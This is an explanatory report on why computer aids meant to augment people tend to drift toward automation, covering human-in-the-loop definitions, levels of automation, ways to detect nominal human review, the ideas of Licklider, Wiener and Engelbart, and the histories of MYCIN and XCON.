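# Intelligence augmentation and why it tends to turn into automation

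## What separates augmenting a person from automating the work?

Intelligence augmentation is the use of computers to increase what people can understand, decide or do, with the people still doing part of the thinking. It became a research programme in the 1960s, after the MIT computer scientist J. C. R. Licklider distinguished a partnership between person and computer from systems in which people remain mainly to help the machine. It is usually contrasted with automation, in which a machine does a task that a person used to do. Many systems that started as aids later did the work themselves, or left a person approving results without examining them. Others have remained aids for decades. The terms need careful use because one program can augment a person and automate part of that person's work at the same time.

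### One loan, four arrangements

A bank clerk must decide whether to lend an applicant $20,000. The clerk types the applicant's income and debts into a spreadsheet, which computes the monthly repayment as a share of income. The clerk looks at that figure, reads the rest of the file, wonders about a gap in the employment history, and then decides.

Now the bank buys software that also reads the file and shows the clerk "approve" or "decline", next to an estimated chance of default. The clerk still makes the final click. *A Human-Centered Approach to the AI Revolution* (2022), an article from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, says a lot of AI in banking, insurance and medicine works roughly this way. A program recognises a pattern or predicts an outcome, and a human expert reviews it. A year later the bank changes a setting so that the software sends its answer to the applicant after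 ten minutes unless the clerk stops it. Finally the bank moves the clerk to another desk and lets the software decide applications alone.

The spreadsheet augments the clerk, but it also automates arithmetic that clerks formerly did by hand. This fits the definition in *Automation* (2003), from the US aviation regulator, the FAA, which describes automation as a device or system independently accomplishing a function that a human formerly carried out. The spreadsheet has no autonomy, which is the extent to which a system chooses and takes actions without a person's approval. The recommending software does far more of the thinking, but it has no autonomy either until the ten-minute timer is added.

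Engineers and officials often describe these differences by a person's place relative to "the loop", meaning the decision process. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) gives the best-known definitions, which come from the debate over robotic weapons. A weapon with a human in the loop selects targets and delivers force only on a human command. With a human on the loop, it acts while an operator supervises and can override it. With the human out of the loop, it needs no human input. In the bank, the clerk is in the loop with the spreadsheet and with the recommendation, on the loop once the timer runs, and out of the loop after moving to another desk.

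Which of these labels fits a person depends on how one draws the loop, as DiNapoli (2026) points out in *The End of the Loop*, a US Army lawyer's case for dropping the vocabulary. If the process is driving a car with adaptive cruise control, the driver steers, switches the system on and off, and is in the loop. If the process is keeping speed and distance, the driver only monitors it and is on the loop. Officials disagree about weapons in the same way. DiNapoli cites Anders Fogh Rasmussen, a former NATO secretary general, who counts a human who gives only the initial order as out of the loop. A bank manager who sets the lending rules each January and never sees an application is similarly hard to classify.

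Civilian usage can be even looser. The European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* list human-in-the-loop as one way to ensure oversight, and *Human Agency and Oversight*, an online guide to the subject, explains the term as the ability of a person to intervene in every decision. This is weaker than requiring a person's approval. The clerk with ten minutes to object can intervene, but the system can act without the clerk's approval. A safer definition of "in the loop" covers only systems that cannot act until a person approves or decides.

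DiNapoli's other complaint is that "in the loop" sets no threshold for the quality of the person's involvement, which is harder to fix with a definition. A clerk who studies each file for half an hour is in the loop, but so is one who clicks "approve" four hundred times in a morning. Human Rights Watch dealt with this problem by treating on-the-loop weapons as effectively out of the loop when the supervision is very limited.

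### Levels and stages

*Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) proposed a finer scale, with ten levels of automation. It studied how an operator and a computer should divide the work of controlling remotely operated vehicles and arms for search and recovery on the seabed. Most people now use the scale as Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens restated it in 2000. This report adds the bank examples.

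| Level | What the computer does | In the bank |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help | The clerk works from a paper file |
| 2 | Offers a complete set of options | The screen lists every loan the bank sells |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | The screen lists three that fit the applicant |
| 4 | Suggests one option | "Decline" appears at the top of the file |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | The clerk clicks and the letter goes out |
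| 6 | Allows a limited time for a veto, then acts | The letter goes out after ten minutes |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | The clerk gets a list of the day's decisions |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only on request | The clerk can look up a decision |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if it decides to | The software reports cases it rates as unusual |
| 10 | Decides everything and ignores the person | No clerk has any part in it |

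The step from level 5 to level 6 matters most for authority because it changes what happens when the person does nothing. At level 5, the software makes a loan only if a clerk approves it, so lending stops while the clerk is away. At level 6, every loan the software proposes goes through unless the clerk objects. The software and the clerk's screen may otherwise be identical.

The spreadsheet has no obvious place in the table because it does real work without offering options or suggesting anything. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens dealt with cases like this by dividing a job into four stages (gathering information, analysing it, deciding, and acting), each of which can have its own level of automation. A modern loan office might automate three of these stages by having software fetch credit records, compute the chance of default and transfer the money, while leaving the decision wholly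 to the clerk.

Sheridan's laboratory at MIT built a machine with a similar profile in the 1970s. An operator taught a robot arm to take a nut off a bolt by recording positions and pressing buttons for commands. The arm gripped the nut, turned it half a revolution and pulled. If it met more than a set amount of resistance, the nut was still on the thread, and the arm repeated the cycle. Otherwise, it put the nut in a box and returned control to the operator, who could also interrupt at any time by pulling on the control stick. The machine automated almost all of the acting and a little of the sensing, but the operator still chose which nut to remove and whether to remove it.

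The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman concludes from such cases that automation can increase without reducing human control, although a single scale from 1 to 10 suggests otherwise. His example in *Human-Centered AI*, an essay in Issues in Science and Technology, is the digital camera, which contains a lot of AI and still lets its users take the picture they want. The camera is a good example but an easy one, because only the photographer has to be satisfied with the photograph. A bank, by contrast, has its own interest in each loan, and it can compare the clerk's record with the software's.

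The border between analysing and deciding is also the weakest of the three that divide the stages. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, treat machine learning as a way to make predictions, which are one input to a decision. Automating the prediction may improve a human decision or may automate the decision outright. Suppose the software puts an applicant's chance of default at 9%. If the clerk weighs that against the applicant's new job and a guarantor, the software has aided the clerk's judgement. If bank policy is to refuse everyone above 8%, the clerk has nothing left to judge and is working at the acting stage when typing "decline".

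### Tasks and jobs

A job consists of many tasks, and most arguments about augmentation depend on whether the writer means the job or a task within it. Lending involves collecting documents, checking income, estimating risk, setting terms and explaining refusals to upset applicants. A machine that takes over the income check automates that task, but it may well augment the clerk, who now has time for the doubtful applications.

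Economists disagree about how useful the distinction is. Brynjolfsson (2022) separates AI that lets people do things they couldn't do before, which keeps them indispensable, from AI that replicates what they already do, which makes machines better substitutes for them. Agrawal and colleagues reply in *The Turing Transformation* (2023) that automating one person's work can augment another's. Their example is London taxi drivers, who typically spent three or four years memorising the street map for a licensing test. Digital maps automated that skill, and taxi drivers' wages fell. The same maps, together with dispatch apps, let almost anyone with a car do the work. The United States had about 200,000 professional taxi and limousine drivers in 2018, and more than ten times that number now drive for Uber alone.

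A small model makes the mechanism explicit. A firm needs two tasks, and its output is Y = min(y₁, y₂), so more of one is useless without more of the other. Only skilled workers do task 1 well, while anyone can do task 2. Each worker has two hours to sell and could earn w an hour elsewhere. An AI system can do task 1 at a cost of c per unit, but splitting the tasks up lowers productivity by a fraction β, because a worker who does both gains something from the combination. At those outside wages, adopting AI pays if

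(1 − β)(1 − c) > w.

With w = 0.3, β = 0.3 and c = 0.4, the left side is 0.42, so the firm adopts. If unskilled workers are plentiful to begin with, the firm can now use all of them, and two hours of work now pays 0.84. That is a gain for unskilled workers, who earned 0.60 before, but may be a loss for skilled workers, who could earn as much as 1. The model derives from a version by Daron Acemoglu that contains only skilled workers, and there adoption can simply lower wages. *Do we want less automation?* (2023), by the same three economists, makes the general point that automating tasks and augmenting labour are not polar opposites.

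They are right about that, but their model measures wages, which are a poor guide to who does the thinking. An Uber driver who follows a map's blue line across the city has gained an income but does no navigating. The map augments this driver in the economic sense, but it does so in the sense that Licklider's successors cared about only if it increases what the driver understands or decides, and on many trips it does not.

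*Building pro-worker artificial intelligence* (Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson, 2026) comes closer to that sense with two imaginary tools for aircraft mechanics. One uses cameras and sensors on a hard hat to direct an untrained worker through each repair, so that "any kid with a screwdriver" could do it. The other takes a trained mechanic's photographs, data and notes, recommends tests and procedures, and generates practice cases to learn from. A person does the repair in both cases, but only the trained mechanic still has something to work out, so counting the people still on the job cannot show whether a system augments them. Real products will seldom fit so clearly into one type or the other, and Gans, in *WTF is pro-worker AI*, a reply to the paper, doubts that anyone knows what "pro-worker" AI is.

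### What "collapse into autonomy" can mean

Someone who predicts that augmentation will turn into autonomy may mean any of three changes. The machine may take over the task, it may take over the authority to decide, or the person may stay while their review becomes a formality. Each change can happen without the others, and each leaves different evidence.

Comparing the work before and after the system arrived shows whether a task has passed from the person to the machine. The comparison covers who estimated the risk, who wrote the first draft, and how many hours each step took. Such a transfer is the most common change and the least alarming by itself, since people also handed tasks to spreadsheets. It counts as a loss of augmentation only if the person didn't take up other thinking in place of that work.

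The simplest way to tell who has authority is to ask what happens if the person does nothing. Contracts, regulations, default permissions and logs can all show this, and a useful figure is the share of actions that the system took before any human approved them. Sometimes the people in charge announce the change. DiNapoli quotes General Terrence O'Shaughnessy, then head of the North American air defence command, who told a Senate committee in 2020 that the military had to move from a human in the loop to a human on the loop so that decisions could keep pace with events. Authority can also pass to the system while people still do most of the work. A bank could have clerks interview every applicant and collect every document, then let software decide alone.

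Nominal review is much harder to detect, because the rules, the settings and the staffing all stay as they were. The obvious measure is how often the reviewer overrules the machine, and it misleads. Let e be the share of cases the software gets wrong, d the share of those errors that the clerk overrules, and f the share of correct answers that the clerk overrules by mistake. The override rate is then

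r = e·d + (1 − e)·f.

Suppose the software is wrong in 20 cases out of 1,000. A perfect clerk overrules exactly those 20, a rate of 2%. A clerk who overrules 20 cases at random has the same rate but catches, on average, less than one error. A very low rate doesn't prove the clerk is idle either, because the software may rarely be wrong. The better measure is the gap between d, the share of wrong answers the clerk overrules, and f, the share of right answers the clerk overrules. If the gap is near zero, the clerk's approval is almost no evidence that the answer is right.

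Measuring d requires cases with known answers. A bank can slip files with known faults into the queue. It can also wait to see who repays, but only for the loans it made, since a rejected applicant never gets the chance to default. Even then, a small gap may mean that the clerk has stopped judging, or that the clerk is judging carefully but the errors are hard to see. To tell which, the bank can give comparable clerks the same files without the recommendation. If they catch faults that clerks with the recommendation miss, the software's answer has replaced the clerks' own checking, which psychologists call automation bias. Working conditions provide supporting evidence, namely how many seconds each file gets, whether the clerk sees anything besides the recommendation, and what consequences a clerk faces for disagreeing.

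The same measurements can also be evidence against a claim of collapse. If people who have used a system for twenty years still do part of the reasoning, nothing happens without their approval, and they still catch planted errors, the system is still an aid, no matter how much of the surrounding work it has automated.

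## What did Licklider and Engelbart propose, and how long did they expect it to last?

Vannevar Bush, who coordinated American scientific research during the Second World War, thought scientists were publishing far more than they could find again. *As We May Think* (Bush, 1945) proposed a desk called the memex, which would store its owner's books, letters and notes on microfilm and project any page onto a screen. Its main novelty was that the owner could permanently join two items, so that either would bring up the other. Bush imagined a reader who wonders why the short Turkish bow did better than the English longbow in the Crusades. The reader links an encyclopedia article to a history, then to tables on the elasticity of materials and a page of handwritten analysis. Years later a friend raises a related subject, and the reader calls up the whole trail of links and copies it for the friend's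 memex.

The reader does all the thinking in this example, and Bush held that "for mature thought there is no mechanical substitute". He would leave only repetitive thought to machines, but he counted any reasoning that runs "along an accepted groove" as repetitive, and he expected machines to draw conclusions from premises as reliably as adding machines add. On this view, machines do more of the thinking each time someone reduces another piece of it to a procedure.

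In 1956 the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby wrote about "amplifying intelligence". He reasoned that solving a problem mostly means selecting the right answer from the possible ones, and that a machine can multiply the selections a person makes. One of his examples is a water bath whose temperature needs correcting 100 times a day. Each correction is a choice between up and down, so a year's work takes 36,500 choices. If building a thermostat takes only 1,000 choices of the same size, the owner gets about 36 correct choices for each one made in building it. The owner gains much more control over the water but no longer makes the corrections, so Ashby's way of amplifying a person's power also automated the person's task.

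### Licklider's record of his own work

Licklider's proposal started from a record of his own working hours, which he tried to keep in the spring and summer of 1957 because he could find no time-and-motion study of scientific thinking. He reported in *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960) that about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think. He spent hours plotting graphs, or teaching an assistant to plot them, and then saw the relationship at once. He once wanted to compare six experiments on how well people understand speech against background noise. No two experimenters had defined the ratio of speech to noise in the same way, so he spent several hours calculating to make the results comparable, and then needed a few seconds to learn what he wanted to know. He was also somewhat embarrassed by how often he chose problems because the clerical work was feasible.

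This is one man's record of himself, and Licklider admitted that the sample was inadequate. Still, the figure gives a rough idea of how much a computer could help. If it does the preparatory work s times as fast, and the thinking itself takes as long as before, the whole job speeds up by a factor of

1 / (0.15 + 0.85/s).

With s = 10, the person finishes a little over four times as fast, and their own 15 per cent now takes up 64 per cent of the time. Because the computer doesn't speed up that part, no computer can raise the overall speedup above 1/0.15, or about 6.7. A very good assistant therefore leaves its user as the slowest part of the process, which gives anyone who wants to go faster a reason to automate the user's part too.

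Some of the 85 per cent was probably thinking too. Converting six incompatible measures into one requires judging what each experimenter meant and which differences matter. A researcher who leaves the conversion to a machine also leaves it those judgments, which partly determine the answer.

In the division of labour that Licklider drew from his record, people would set the goals and criteria, form the hypotheses and ask the questions. They would also judge the computer's contributions and handle very unlikely situations for which nobody had written a routine. He thought handling such situations was already one of an operator's most important jobs, since there are many unlikely events and their probabilities add up. The computer would turn a hypothesis into a model, test it against data, run simulations, plot graphs and do the other routine work between decisions. It would also do some of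 the judging. It would evaluate suggested courses of action where the statistics allowed, and do as much diagnosis and pattern-matching "as it profitably can", though with "a clearly secondary status" in those areas. Licklider didn't explain what would keep it secondary once it could profitably do more.

Licklider did see that the human and computer contributions might be impossible to separate. In his example, an officer and a computer both come up with relevant precedents, and the computer then suggests what the officer already felt was right. He insisted that this was not far-fetched, because the computers of SAGE, the American air defence system, already suggested courses of action. In such a case it is hard to tell whether the officer is still judging, because an officer who had stopped thinking about precedents and simply agreed would leave the same record.

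### What the partnership needed

None of this was possible with the computers of 1960. Licklider gave the example of a commander trying to direct a battle with one. The commander formulates the problem today and spends tomorrow with a programmer. Next week the computer takes 5 minutes to assemble the program and 47 seconds to run it. It prints a 20-foot sheet of numbers that suggests a tactic worth simulating, but by then the battle is over.

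Licklider listed several obstacles. A large computer was too fast and too expensive to sit idle while one person thought, so many people would have to share it (time-sharing). He hoped to see "thinking centers" in 10 or 15 years that combined a library with shared computers, with wide-band lines between the centers and leased wires to their users. Storing a good part of the technical literature would take billions of bits and, at the prices of the time, billions of dollars, so he expected books to remain. Computers also needed memories that people could search by half-remembered names, and desk-top screens on which a person and a computer could both write and draw.

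Licklider thought speech recognition would be useful mainly to military commanders, who might have only ten minutes to make a critical decision and couldn't be taken away from work to learn typing. He thought a company president had time for briefings and would want a computer only as a hobby. A useful recogniser would have to recognise about 2,000 words. Nobody could build one yet, but he knew of several organisations that would happily try to do so in five years.

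Licklider thought language was perhaps the most serious obstacle, because programmers had to give computers exact steps, whereas people give each other goals. A traveller leaving Boston for Los Angeles, for example, seldom writes down the whole route first. Licklider saw two ways to let people instruct computers as they instruct each other. Programmers could write a stock of routines that the operator would call by name and combine as needed, or they could write programs that worked out for themselves how to reach a stated goal. He thought the stock of routines was simpler and unduly neglected, but he called the implications of goal-seeking programs far-reaching.

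A person who calls routines by name still chooses the method, but a goal-seeking program makes that choice for them. An engineer who wanted the computer to work longer without a person would also build such a program. Licklider's research programme therefore included work that could serve either augmentation or automation.

### An interim of 10 or 500 years

Licklider knew that people could end up as the machine's assistants. In older machinery, he wrote, the operator supplied the direction and the machine extended the operator's arm or eye. Automation had since replaced many operators, and those who remained were there "more to help than to be helped". In some large control systems, they mainly did the jobs that engineers had found infeasible to automate. Licklider called such systems "semi-automatic" and did not count them as symbiosis, because their designers had tried to make them fully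 automatic and failed.

He gave no example at that point, but SAGE stood for Semi-Automatic Ground Environment. Stockman's *Generative AI and the Ethical Risks Associated with Human-Computer Symbiosis* describes it as an expensive system, soon outdated, that the US government used to watch for intrusions into its airspace. Licklider had already played on the name in his 1957 paper "The Truly SAGE System, or Toward a Man-Machine System for Thinking". If his description of semi-automatic systems fits SAGE, its engineers aimed at automation from the start and left the operators whatever the machine could not yet do, so SAGE is not a case of augmentation turning into automation. Jobs like those operators' shrink as the machine improves, even if nobody decides to remove the person.

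Licklider also expected the partnership he proposed to end. He thought it entirely possible that machines would outdo the human brain at most of what it does. A program by Herbert Gelernter was already proving theorems in plane geometry at about the pace of Brooklyn high school students, and with similar mistakes. To avoid an argument with "(other) enthusiasts for artificial intelligence", Licklider conceded that machines alone would dominate thinking in the distant future. Before that, he expected a fairly long interim in which people and computers would make the main intellectual advances together.

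Licklider based the length of the interim on an Air Force study group's estimate that machines would not do much militarily significant thinking on their own before 1980. That left perhaps 5 years to develop symbiosis and 15 to use it. He was surer of the order of events than of their dates, and added that "the 15 may be 10 or 500". Counting from 1965, the interim might end anywhere from 1975 to 2465, a range too wide to be much of a forecast.

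The same expectation affects his division of labour. He wrote that people would supply the goals and motivation, "at least in the early years". In the paper's opening summary, he wrote that people would set the goals but left out this qualification, which may be why accounts of his work often omit it. He did not discuss how anyone would know when the early years had ended, or who would set the goals after that.

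Two months after Licklider's paper, the journal Science published a warning by Norbert Wiener, the MIT mathematician who had founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) argued that a machine need not be more intelligent than people to escape their control, because being faster may be enough. A driver who understands a car perfectly can still hit a wall if they see it too late. Similarly, people may be free to criticise what a machine does but finish their criticism long after it could have helped.

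Licklider and Wiener had both noticed that computers work much faster than people. Licklider treated this as a problem of cost and solved it by having many users share one computer. Sharing keeps an expensive computer busy, but it gives users no more time to judge its proposals.

Wiener added that the power to stop a machine is of little use without the information to use it well. He compared an operator without that information to a patient with ataxia, whose muscles are sound but who cannot stand up because he gets no signals about the position of his limbs. A bottle factory programmed for maximum output might bankrupt its owner by making bottles that cannot be sold, before the owner learns that production should have stopped six months earlier. He concluded that if people cannot interfere with a machine once it has started, they had better be sure that the purpose they put into it is the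 one they really want.

His best evidence about learning machines was a checkers program that could beat its own programmer after 10 to 20 hours of play. That is weak support for his fears about machines that learn to fight wars, but his argument from speed doesn't depend on learning. It applies whenever a person must evaluate a faster machine, and Licklider had made evaluation one of the person's main jobs.

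### Engelbart's augmented person

Douglas Engelbart, an electrical engineer at the Stanford Research Institute (SRI) in California, described the programme most fully in *Augmenting Human Intellect* (Engelbart, 1962), a report to the Air Force. He aimed to increase a person's ability to approach a complex problem, understand it as well as they need to, and solve it. He had in mind diplomats, lawyers, scientists, executives and designers, and problems that last twenty minutes or twenty years.

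Engelbart thought people were already augmented a good deal. Someone from a society without cars has the same senses and muscles as a city driver, but cannot drive through traffic without the right concepts, habits and practice. Engelbart therefore treated a human being, together with language, artefacts, methods and the training needed to use them, as a single system. He called it H-LAM/T, for "Human using Language, Artifacts, and Methodology, in which he is Trained". In his view, a computer is only a new artefact in this system, and it will do little good if the language, methods and training stay the same.

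*A Conceptual Framework for the Augmentation of Man's Intellect* (Engelbart, 1963) illustrates the point with a writing machine. The writer runs a stylus over passages in an old draft, and the machine retypes them in a new one. At first this only saves copying. But a writer who can rearrange a draft easily can also start by writing down thoughts in any order, keep more elaborate files, and attempt arguments that were previously too complicated to manage. Engelbart was more interested in these later changes than in the saved copying.

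Engelbart described the finished system through the example of an architect designing a building for a steep hillside below a road. The architect works at a screen about three feet on a side with a computer that Engelbart called the "clerk". The architect specifies an excavation, a six-inch floor slab and twelve-inch concrete walls, and the clerk draws them from any angle. When the architect asks about glare, the clerk computes that one window will reflect strongly onto the road between 6 and 6:30 on midsummer mornings. It then runs through the daily movements of the people who will use the building and finds where they will get in each other's way. The architect can save the design, with the reasoning behind it, for a builder or client to explore and annotate.

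Engelbart's computer "clerk" does a great deal of calculation but never proposes a building. In Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens's four stages of automation, Engelbart had automated much of the analysis but none of the decision-making. The same equipment could have done more, since a computer that can find the glare could also try other positions for the window and recommend one.

The definition did not require it either. Engelbart at first rejected Ashby's term "intelligence amplification" for his work, then accepted it in a special sense. He applied it to the whole H-LAM/T system, which could do more than an unaided person, and did not hope to raise anyone's native intelligence. But such a system may solve more problems while the person in it understands less. Engelbart did not want that. He assumed that most of the system's activity would develop the person's understanding, from which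 the key decision would come. However, he had no measure of this understanding, and he said no existing theory could adequately evaluate the system as a whole.

Engelbart set no end date for any of this because he was thinking about how much people had left to gain. He argued that people's effectiveness was unlikely to be limited by their intelligence, and that dozens of disciplines could contribute improvements to the means they used. He expected the improvements to continue until all those disciplines stopped advancing. Licklider was thinking about what machines might learn to do, and had estimated 15 years, though he allowed that it could be several centuries.

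### The laboratory and its inheritance

Engelbart recommended starting with tools for computer programmers, who could then use them to build better tools. He called this bootstrapping. *Historic Firsts*, a history from the Doug Engelbart Institute, which continues his work, describes the idea as extending to people as well as software, with his own team serving as the test subjects and continually changing its methods along with its equipment. Funding for a laboratory began to arrive in 1963. According to the Computer History Museum, much of the help came from Robert Taylor, a protégé of Licklider, first at NASA and then at the Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA).

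On 9 December 1968 the group showed its On-Line System to a computer conference in San Francisco. People could use it to write, edit, run programs and schedule work, with a mouse in one hand and a five-finger keyset under the other. In *Doug Engelbart Introduction by Charles Irby*, Irby, who later worked for Engelbart, remembers going to the 90-minute session without knowing what to expect and being "completely blown away". The demonstration proved that a person could work this way, at a time when few people had ever used a computer interactively, but it could not show that working this way helped people solve hard problems better. The main long trial of that idea involved the people who had built the system.

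The difficulties began when Engelbart tried to add other users, as Bardini and Friedewald (2002) describe in *Chronicle of the Death of a Laboratory*. In 1967 he had volunteered to run an information centre for ARPA's new computer network, the ARPANET, hoping that it would lead researchers elsewhere to use his system, but they mostly wanted a library. His group also built the Journal, a permanent, numbered and linked record of its discussions, which gathered more than 30,000 entries in five years. The Journal and its mail system never caught on outside the laboratory because simpler mail programs were available.

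Meanwhile, several of the engineers who had built the On-Line System left in 1970 and 1971 for Xerox's new Palo Alto Research Center. In 1972 Engelbart turned to the human part of H-LAM/T and divided the staff into four groups, with compulsory weekly meetings of at least two hours. The staff complained about unclear roles and Engelbart's leadership, and some later took a commercial self-awareness course called Erhard Seminars Training. Bardini and Friedewald rely on a lightly fictionalised memoir for their account of the course, so its details should be treated with some caution. The laboratory's internal memos are firmer evidence. According to one, outsiders considered the project "somewhat of a joke", and another, from late 1973, contains the admission that the staff had often seen the network's needs only in terms of their own system.

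The sponsor, ARPA's computing office, was changing too. Telepolis' *Creating the Needed Interface* traces this partly to the Mansfield Amendment of 1969, in which Congress required defence-funded basic research to have a direct and apparent military purpose. A plan to improve human thinking in general was hard to defend under that rule, and ARPA withdrew its support later in the 1970s.

Much of the equipment, the artefacts in Engelbart's abbreviation, spread without most of the language, methods and training. The mouse, linked documents and editing on a screen became ordinary parts of personal computing, in which the Xerox centre took a leading role. Few people adopted the keyset, the Journal, the common training or the habit of redesigning a group's methods together with its tools. Silicon Valley Watcher's *Exclusive interview with seminal 1960s computer visionary Doug Engelbart* partly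 attributes this to the personal computer, which gave each user a separate machine, while Engelbart had wanted many people to share a powerful one. According to the Doug Engelbart Institute, he had also considered the human side much harder to change than the tools.

This was a serious failure for Engelbart, but it is a poor example of augmentation turning into automation. The people he had meant to help got some of his tools, used them in their own ways, and went on doing the thinking themselves, as later users of spreadsheets and design software did.

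### One office for two programmes

The researchers who wanted to augment human intelligence and those who wanted to build an artificial kind are often described as opposing camps, but they had close ties. According to Stockman, ARPA's computing office, whose first director was Licklider, funded both Engelbart's laboratory and Marvin Minsky's AI laboratory, and Minsky named Licklider as one of his mentors. Stockman still contrasts the two camps, writing that Minsky pursued "an entirely different philosophy" from that of Licklider, Engelbart and Wiener.

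The two programmes did have different tests of success. Gelernter's geometry program succeeded if it proved a theorem by itself, while Engelbart's system succeeded only if somebody using it could understand or do more. The account of two camps is right about these tests but less accurate about the people and the techniques. Licklider counted himself among the AI enthusiasts by using the word "other", and his partnership needed speech recognition, pattern recognition and programs that could pursue a goal, all problems for AI research. Bardini and Friedewald count AI among the influences on Engelbart. Engelbart himself wrote that the development of "artificial intelligence" had in a real sense been going on for centuries, meaning the tools and methods cultures use to extend the mind.

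As far as the memos show, the troubles of Engelbart's laboratory came from its users, its staff and its sponsor, not from losing a contest with Minsky's laboratory. Licklider disagreed with Engelbart about how long machines would need people. He promoted the partnership but expected machines to eventually do without it, and nothing in his plan was meant to prevent that.

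## What happened to expert systems and decision support?

Licklider had expected computers to help with diagnosis, though in a secondary role. By the late 1970s, a few programs could choose treatments within a narrow field about as well as specialists. Researchers called them expert systems because they applied rules that human experts had supplied. One of the best known, MYCIN from Stanford University, recommended antibiotics for patients with serious infections.

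*The Context of the MYCIN Experiments* reports that MYCIN's builders first planned a program that would monitor doctors' prescriptions and warn them about unsuitable antibiotics. To recognise a bad choice, the program would have needed to know almost as much as a specialist, which would also have enabled it to give advice. It would also have needed data from three separate Stanford computers. The builders made it a consultant instead, partly because that was easier. Doctors could type in the details themselves, so nobody had to link the computers.

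### How MYCIN reached a conclusion

One of MYCIN's roughly 500 rules helps identify a bacterium grown from a patient's blood. Van Melle's *The Structure of the MYCIN System* gives the rule in both code and English: if the organism is gram-negative (a result of a standard staining test), rod-shaped and anaerobic, there is "suggestive evidence (.6)" that it is *Bacteroides*. The 0.6 is a certainty factor, a number from −1 (disproved) to 1 (certain) that expresses how strongly the conditions support the conclusion.

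The facts about the patient have certainty factors too. Say the stain is certain (1.0), the rod shape is fairly clear (0.8), and the evidence that the organism is anaerobic is a little weaker (0.7). As *Details of the Consultation System* explains, the program takes the lowest of these, 0.7, as its belief in all three conditions together. Had any of them been 0.2 or less, it would have treated the condition as false and dropped the rule. It then multiplies by the rule's own factor:

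0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42.

If a second rule independently supports *Bacteroides* with a factor of 0.3, that evidence removes 30 per cent of the remaining doubt:

0.42 + 0.3 × (1 − 0.42) ≈ 0.59.

MYCIN works backwards from the goal of finding out whether any organism needs treatment. It looks up the rules that could settle this, then the rules that could settle their conditions, and asks the doctor when the rules cannot supply an answer. Once it identifies *Bacteroides* as a possible cause, another rule proposes drugs, with clindamycin and chloramphenicol ranked equal first and erythromycin some way below them. If the patient has meningitis, another rule excludes clindamycin and erythromycin, which leaves chloramphenicol as the strongest candidate.

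Whenever MYCIN asked a question, the doctor could type WHY to see the rule it was trying to apply. Typing WHY again showed the rule that needed the first one, and HOW showed where an earlier conclusion came from. Doctors could check the reasoning only to a limited extent, because many rules left out the medical causes that connected the conditions to the conclusion. The builders had assumed that students would learn about infections by running the program and asking it questions, but later decided that the rules alone did not give students a coherent picture of the subject.

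### A good score and no users

Yu, Fagan and colleagues tested MYCIN on ten difficult cases of meningitis in *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*, a study first published in 1979. A doctor who did not know the program's methods chose the cases from the records of a county hospital. MYCIN, five Stanford specialists, a research fellow, a resident and a medical student each prescribed from the same written summaries, before anyone had identified the organism. The people could use textbooks and take as long as they liked. The researchers added the treatment each patient had actually received, which made ten prescriptions per case.

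Eight outside specialists then rated all 100 prescriptions without knowing who had written them or that one prescriber was a computer. They counted a prescription as acceptable if it matched their own choice or was a reasonable alternative.

| Prescriber | Ratings of "acceptable", out of 80 | Cases in which a majority of raters (five or more of the eight) accepted the treatment | Cases in which the treatment missed a treatable organism |
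|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 52 (65%) | 7 | 0 |
| Highest-rated Stanford specialist | 50 (62.5%) | 5 | 1 |
| Research fellow | 48 (60%) | 5 | 1 |
| Doctors who treated the patients | 46 (57.5%) | 7 | 0 |
| Resident | 36 (45%) | 3 | 1 |
| Lowest-rated Stanford specialist | 34 (42.5%) | 3 | 0 |
| Student | 24 (30%) | 1 | 3 |

The five Stanford specialists averaged 55.5 per cent. MYCIN beat the best of them by two ratings out of 80, on only ten cases, so the study is good evidence that MYCIN matched the specialists but not that it surpassed them. MYCIN also chose drugs more selectively than the doctors who had treated the patients. They had given two or three drugs in eight of the cases, and in six of those one drug or none would have been enough.

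The raters often disagreed with each other, which helps explain why MYCIN scored only 65 per cent. In one case four of them chose penicillin, as MYCIN did, and the other four rejected it because they wanted a second drug as well. For the history of augmentation, the study's more important limit is that no doctor in it used MYCIN's advice. The builders wanted to help doctors who lacked a specialist's experience, but they tested whether the program could stand in for the specialist.

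They never ran the hospital trial they had planned, and they stopped work on the program's medical rules in 1978. They explain why in *Major Lessons from This Work*, the closing chapter of their book. A consultation took 50 or 60 typed answers, and few doctors wanted to type anything. Some of the answers were already stored on other computers in the same building. Doctors couldn't enter an important fact until the program asked for it, and most would rather have phoned a colleague. The program needed expensive research computers and covered only a few kinds of infection. After three years, the only agencies willing to fund the work were interested in the AI and not the medicine.

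MYCIN's builders had believed that a program that solved an important problem well would be adopted without further effort, but they came to regard this as naive. Doctors at a teaching hospital may not have needed or wanted the help, and the builders seldom met doctors elsewhere who might have. Because doctors never adopted MYCIN, they continued to make the whole decision themselves. Its failure is therefore little evidence of how using an expert system affects a person's judgement.

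### XCON and its supervisors

A much less glamorous program did enter daily use. Digital Equipment Corporation, a computer maker in Massachusetts, let customers pick their own combinations of parts, so almost every order was different. Employees called technical editors checked that the parts would work together, noticed what was missing and told technicians how to assemble the machine. Polit, an insider, wrote in *R1 And Beyond* (1984) that this work was a bottleneck Digital had often tried and failed to automate.

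In December 1978 the company turned to John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University, who wrote a program called R1 and later XCON. It reasoned in the opposite direction from MYCIN, starting with the parts on the order and applying whichever rules fitted until it had placed everything in the cabinets. In *The Formative Years*, McDermott describes how six experts checked its work on 50 recent orders in late 1979. They found 12 mistakes, ten of them in details finer than the human configurers normally worked out. The program needed about two and a half minutes of computer time per order. The experts took eight hours to check the first order and about an hour for each one after that.

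Digital then made the technical editor for that model of computer the program's "supervisor", who examined every diagram before technicians used it. These checks were more than a formality, since the plants reported problems with about 40 per cent of orders from May to December 1980. The causes fell fairly evenly into five groups: wrong component data, wrong rules, missing rules, mistakes in the order as typed, and confusion by the person reporting the problem. The first three were the program's fault and affected about 24 per cent of orders. In about another 8 per cent, the human checker had objected to something that was not a problem.

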